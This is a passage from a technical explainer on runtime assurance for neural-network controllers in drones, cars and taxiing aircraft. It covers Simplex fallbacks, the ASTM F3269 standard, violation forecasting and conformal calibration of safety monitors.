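If $b$ is the flying time left in the battery, the drone has to begin its landing while

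$$b\ \ge\ t_{\text{check}}+t_{\text{fly}}+t_{\text{land}}$$

Suppose the drone has 90 seconds of battery left and needs 60 to fly to a site and land, which leaves 30 seconds for checking. The full-resolution re-examination that Guerin and colleagues tested took 2.12 seconds per image, so the drone could check 14 images. With dropout, the check took 34.53 seconds per image, so the drone could not finish one. Each extra second of checking uses one second of the drone's battery, whereas the car in the earlier example travels another 15 metres in that time.

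A fallback that is reasonable in one place can be dangerous in another. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe ALAADy, a German Aerospace Center study of cargo drones that fly over unpopulated areas. If the drone crosses a stored boundary, the monitor ends the flight so that the drone cannot fly on over a populated area. Ending a flight this way over a city could bring the drone down on a busy road.

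### More than one fallback

A single fallback can make the system too cautious, because the learned controller is allowed to operate only where that fallback can recover. Adding fallbacks enlarges this region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with several checked fallback controllers for a path-following mobile robot. The system calculates the recoverable region for the current context and can switch between fallbacks during recovery.

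They report that the robot remained safe when they injected faults. The system also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by behavioural cloning, which means imitating recorded examples. Simplex suits such controllers because their mistakes can take them into situations missing from the examples. The result concerns path tracking, where a safe region is fairly easy to describe mathematically. Describing one is harder for a robot arm folding laundry or carrying a full cup.

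The 2026 embedding-based monitor, for example, can detect that a robot arm has entered a forbidden stage of its task. But if the forbidden event is dropping a glass, detecting it from the current image is too late for stopping the arm to help. The fallback would need some way to recover from the drop.

Engineers may also want a fallback that is too complicated to verify in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replace advance proof of the fallback with checks during operation. The system can store a complete recovery plan that has passed its check, and accept a new command only if another plan that passes will be available afterwards. If the next plan fails the check, the vehicle carries out the stored one. Mehmood and colleagues prove the architecture safe and demonstrate it on groups of F-16 aircraft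 controlled by neural networks that occasionally give unsafe commands.

Instead of switching controllers, the vehicle can sometimes use shielding, in which a program changes only the unsafe command, for example by reducing the requested speed. This disrupts the journey less than switching does, but it requires the same information about the surroundings, because the program must determine which commands are safe.

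### The aviation standard, ASTM F3269

The standards organisation ASTM International turned this design into a standard for unmanned aircraft in 2017. The current edition, F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, came out in November 2021. It applies to any "complex function", including a neural network, that lacks the usual aviation evidence.

The standard has a separate name for each part of the system:

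| ASTM's term | What it does |
|---|---|
| Complex Function | Normally controls the aircraft or supplies data; here, the learned component |
| Input Manager | Checks and conditions data before the other parts use them |
| Safety Monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects the source of the output |
| Recovery Function | Acts as the fallback |
| RTA Switch | Passes on the output of exactly one source (RTA stands for run-time assurance) |

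Designers set an outer boundary, the predefined bounds, beyond which the system has failed, and an inner boundary, the trigger threshold, which starts the fallback when crossed. The altitude monitor at the beginning, for example, had a limit at 120 metres and an alarm at 110. The gap between the boundaries has to be large enough for the whole recovery, and ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.

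They also have to calculate where the system works. If $D_{M_j}$ contains the conditions in which monitor $j$ can detect misbehaviour, and $D_{F_i}$ those in which fallback $i$ can keep the aircraft safe, the coverage is

$$D=\Big(\bigcup_i D_{F_i}\Big)\cap\Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

Suppose a monitor works at heights from 20 to 50 metres and a parachute works above 30, so the system's coverage is 30 to 50 metres. At 25 metres, the monitor can detect a fault but the drone has no fallback. At 80 metres, the parachute would work but the monitor cannot be relied on to open it. ASTM allows designers to use the system only within its coverage, so this drone would need another monitor or fallback before it could fly at either height.

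ASTM also recommends, but does not require, that designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent chattering, which is rapid switching between controllers. For example, a car that brakes at 26.25 metres could wait until the distance has grown to 35 metres before returning control to the network. ASTM also warns against using the architecture to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

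The standard makes it easier to change a network after certification, because the evidence for safety comes mainly from the monitor, switch and fallback. But Nagarajan and colleagues write that these parts must reach the assurance level that the complex function (here, the network) would have needed. If a failure of the network could be catastrophic, all three have to meet the highest level.

### Two studies of taxiing aircraft

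*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) describes the taxiing demonstration that Cofer and colleagues built to the 2017 edition of the standard. A network estimates the centre line's position from camera images, and a controller steers by that estimate.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) gives the system two safety goals: keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway, and avoid unnecessary stops. The second goal matters because an aircraft stopped on a runway obstructs others. The system uses several different monitors, built with conventional algorithms that engineers can verify. Some check the network's output, and others check the aircraft directly, such as whether it is still on the runway.

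According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the team simulated a defect in the network and showed the monitoring system intervening to keep the aircraft safe. The system prevented every runway departure, which is good evidence that the switching worked for the defects the team tried. It is weaker evidence about errors the team did not anticipate, because the same engineers chose both the defects and the monitors.

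In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann (2024) began instead by looking for the conditions in which such a network fails. Their program ran taxiing simulations of about three minutes each and chose new cases near the boundary between success and failure. They used the results to write rules for a temporal-logic monitor.

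The network was trained on images taken at 9 am. It worked well around noon, but its success rate fell after 2 pm, when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway, and it effectively stopped working later in the afternoon. For this reason, He and Schumann allow the system to operate only between 9 am and 2.30 pm. That window includes half an hour after the decline began, so a cautious operator would stop at 2 pm or measure the light directly. Limits based on clock time also have to change with the season and the direction of the runway.

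The team also compared two networks. The first performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the camera lens. The second was less accurate but also less sensitive to dirt. The monitor switches to the second network when it detects dirt on one of those parts, and to a conventional fallback if neither network meets the requirements. This can keep the aircraft moving where a simpler system would have to stop.

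One rule prevents the aircraft from staying near the right edge while pointing further right for more than ten seconds. At 5 metres per second and 5 degrees off course, it would drift about 4.4 metres in that time, so the zone that counts as "near the edge" must be at least 4.4 metres wide, plus the distance needed to recover.

But the rule uses the network's own estimates of position and direction. If the network estimates that the aircraft is in the centre while it is rolling off the runway, the rule raises no alarm. The same problem affects the choice between networks, which depends partly on the estimated distance from the centre line. He and Schumann add satellite navigation to improve the monitor but do not treat its measurements as verified. They don't report how many runway departures the switching prevented, so the study gives stronger evidence for the choice of rules than for the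 complete system.

### Forecasting a violation

A monitor can give the vehicle more time to respond by predicting violations. Stocco and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator in their 2020 paper, *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They trained autoencoders on images from normal driving and treated a rising reconstruction error as a sign that the car was about to misbehave. The method predicted 77 per cent of misbehaviours, up to six seconds ahead.

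The longest warning was six seconds, in which a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 90 metres, far more than it needs to stop. But neither the longest warning nor the average is enough for a safety argument. If half the warnings came three seconds ahead and half came 0.2 seconds ahead, the average would be 1.6 seconds, but the 0.2-second warnings would still be too late.

An unusual image is also only indirect evidence of danger. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, predict the danger itself. They point out that a car may mistake a horse-drawn carriage for a truck and still keep a safe distance from it. For a taxiing aircraft that must stay within 5 metres of the centre line, their safety metric is

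$$y_t=|c_t|-5$$

where $c_t$ is the actual distance from the line. Unlike a robustness value, this metric is negative when the aircraft is safe. At 4.2 metres from the line it is −0.8.

The monitor works in three steps:

1. It collects the network's recent outputs, the recent values of the safety metric, and facts about the situation such as the weather.
2. A forecasting network predicts a probability distribution for the metric at each of the next few time steps.
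3. The monitor raises an alarm if a cautious value from the upper end of the distribution is zero or more.

If the median forecast is −0.5 but the 95th percentile is 0.2, the monitor raises an alarm even though the aircraft will probably stay within the limit. Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting networks on the taxiing task and on lane keeping by a car. The Temporal Fusion Transformer was the most accurate for imminent violations, where the network forecasts only as far ahead as the minimum time needed to react. Its speed and memory use were also acceptable.

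The method needs no access to the inside of the perception network, which is useful when another company supplied the network. It does need the vehicle's true distance from the centre line. Sharifi and colleagues define this distance by satellite position, so an operator has to allow for errors in that measurement. If the measurement could be wrong by 2 metres, the monitor should use a limit of 3 metres instead of 5.

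### What a 95 per cent guarantee covers

A forecaster's own 95th percentile may be wrong. Conformal calibration can correct it, and the method by Lindemann and colleagues applies this to whole temporal-logic formulas. One version works with the robustness value. Let $\hat\rho$ be the value predicted for a complete run and $\rho$ the value it turns out to have. From 99 recorded runs, the engineer calculates how optimistic each prediction was, $\hat\rho_i-\rho_i$, and takes the 95th smallest result as a margin $C$. For a new run from the same source,

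$$P(\rho\ge\hat\rho-C)\ge0.95$$

and the monitor raises an alarm if $\hat\rho-C$ is not above zero. Suppose a car must always keep at least 2 metres from other vehicles, and $C$ is 1.1 metres. If the predicted smallest gap is 3.5 metres, $\hat\rho$ is 1.5 and the lower bound is 0.4, so the car continues. If the predicted gap is 2.8 metres, the lower bound is −0.3 and the monitor raises an alarm.

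The 95 per cent guarantee means that at most 5 per cent of all runs break the rule without raising an alarm. The share that break the rule can be higher among the runs without an alarm. If only a fifth of all runs raise no alarm, up to a quarter of those could break the rule.

The figure also applies to only one prediction per run, made at a fixed point. A monitor that predicts ten times a second has 600 chances a minute to be wrong. The engineer can cover every prediction in a run by scoring each calibration run by its most optimistic prediction. This increases the margin and causes more alarms.

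Using the fallback can then undermine the calibration. Suppose the learned controller drove without interruption in the 99 recorded runs. In operation, an alarm makes the car brake hard, its camera tilts forward, and the traffic behind reacts. When the learned controller regains control, the car is in a situation that those runs do not contain. Recording new runs with the monitor on helps, but recalculating the margin changes when alarms occur, which changes the data again. The team should fix the margin first and then count the complete system's misses on fresh runs.

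Weather has a similar effect. If new conditions change the probability of any event by at most 10 percentage points, a 95 per cent guarantee falls to 85 per cent. But nobody can calculate the maximum change for snow before collecting data in snow. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues note in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) that such a shift can invalidate a threshold's calibration even if it doesn't immediately make the vehicle unsafe. They treat a threshold estimated from tests as evidence, not as a formal guarantee.

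### Can a simple fallback make up for unreliable perception?

The best argument for Simplex is that engineers can prove something useful without understanding the network. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof does not get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to redo it when they change that controller. The car's braking condition, for example, involves only four quantities.

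The argument is weakest for one of those quantities, the distance to the obstacle. If a network supplies the distance and has missed a pedestrian, the monitor uses the distance to the next object the network did detect. The car then hits the pedestrian even though the monitor's calculation is correct. Zheng and colleagues make the same objection, using the example of a pedestrian missing from a scene graph. Collins Aerospace also asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

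ASTM's rules allow a fallback to use only assured data, meaning data with enough evidence behind them, and require the Input Manager to check all other data first. These checks can stop a corrupted sensor reading, but not an error that the network repeats in every image.

A better fallback cannot compensate for errors that the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor detects 90 per cent of dangerous perception errors and the fallback then succeeds 999 times out of 1,000. About 10.1 per cent of the errors still lead to harm. A perfect fallback would only reduce this to 10 per cent, so the team would gain far more by improving the monitor.

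The guarantee is therefore most convincing when the monitor can measure the danger without the network. A taxiing aircraft can compare its position from satellite navigation with a map of the runway. A car can use lidar to measure the distance to anything solid ahead, whether or not the network recognises it. It can also drive slowly enough to stop within the distance its sensors cover. If fog reduces that distance to 20 metres, the car with the 0.5-second delay must stay below about 46 kilometres per hour on a dry road and 34 on a wet one.

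A drone making an emergency landing has fewer such measurements. It can measure its height and battery charge, and its designers can calculate how far the wind might carry it. But it still depends on its camera and the network that labels the images to distinguish grass from road.
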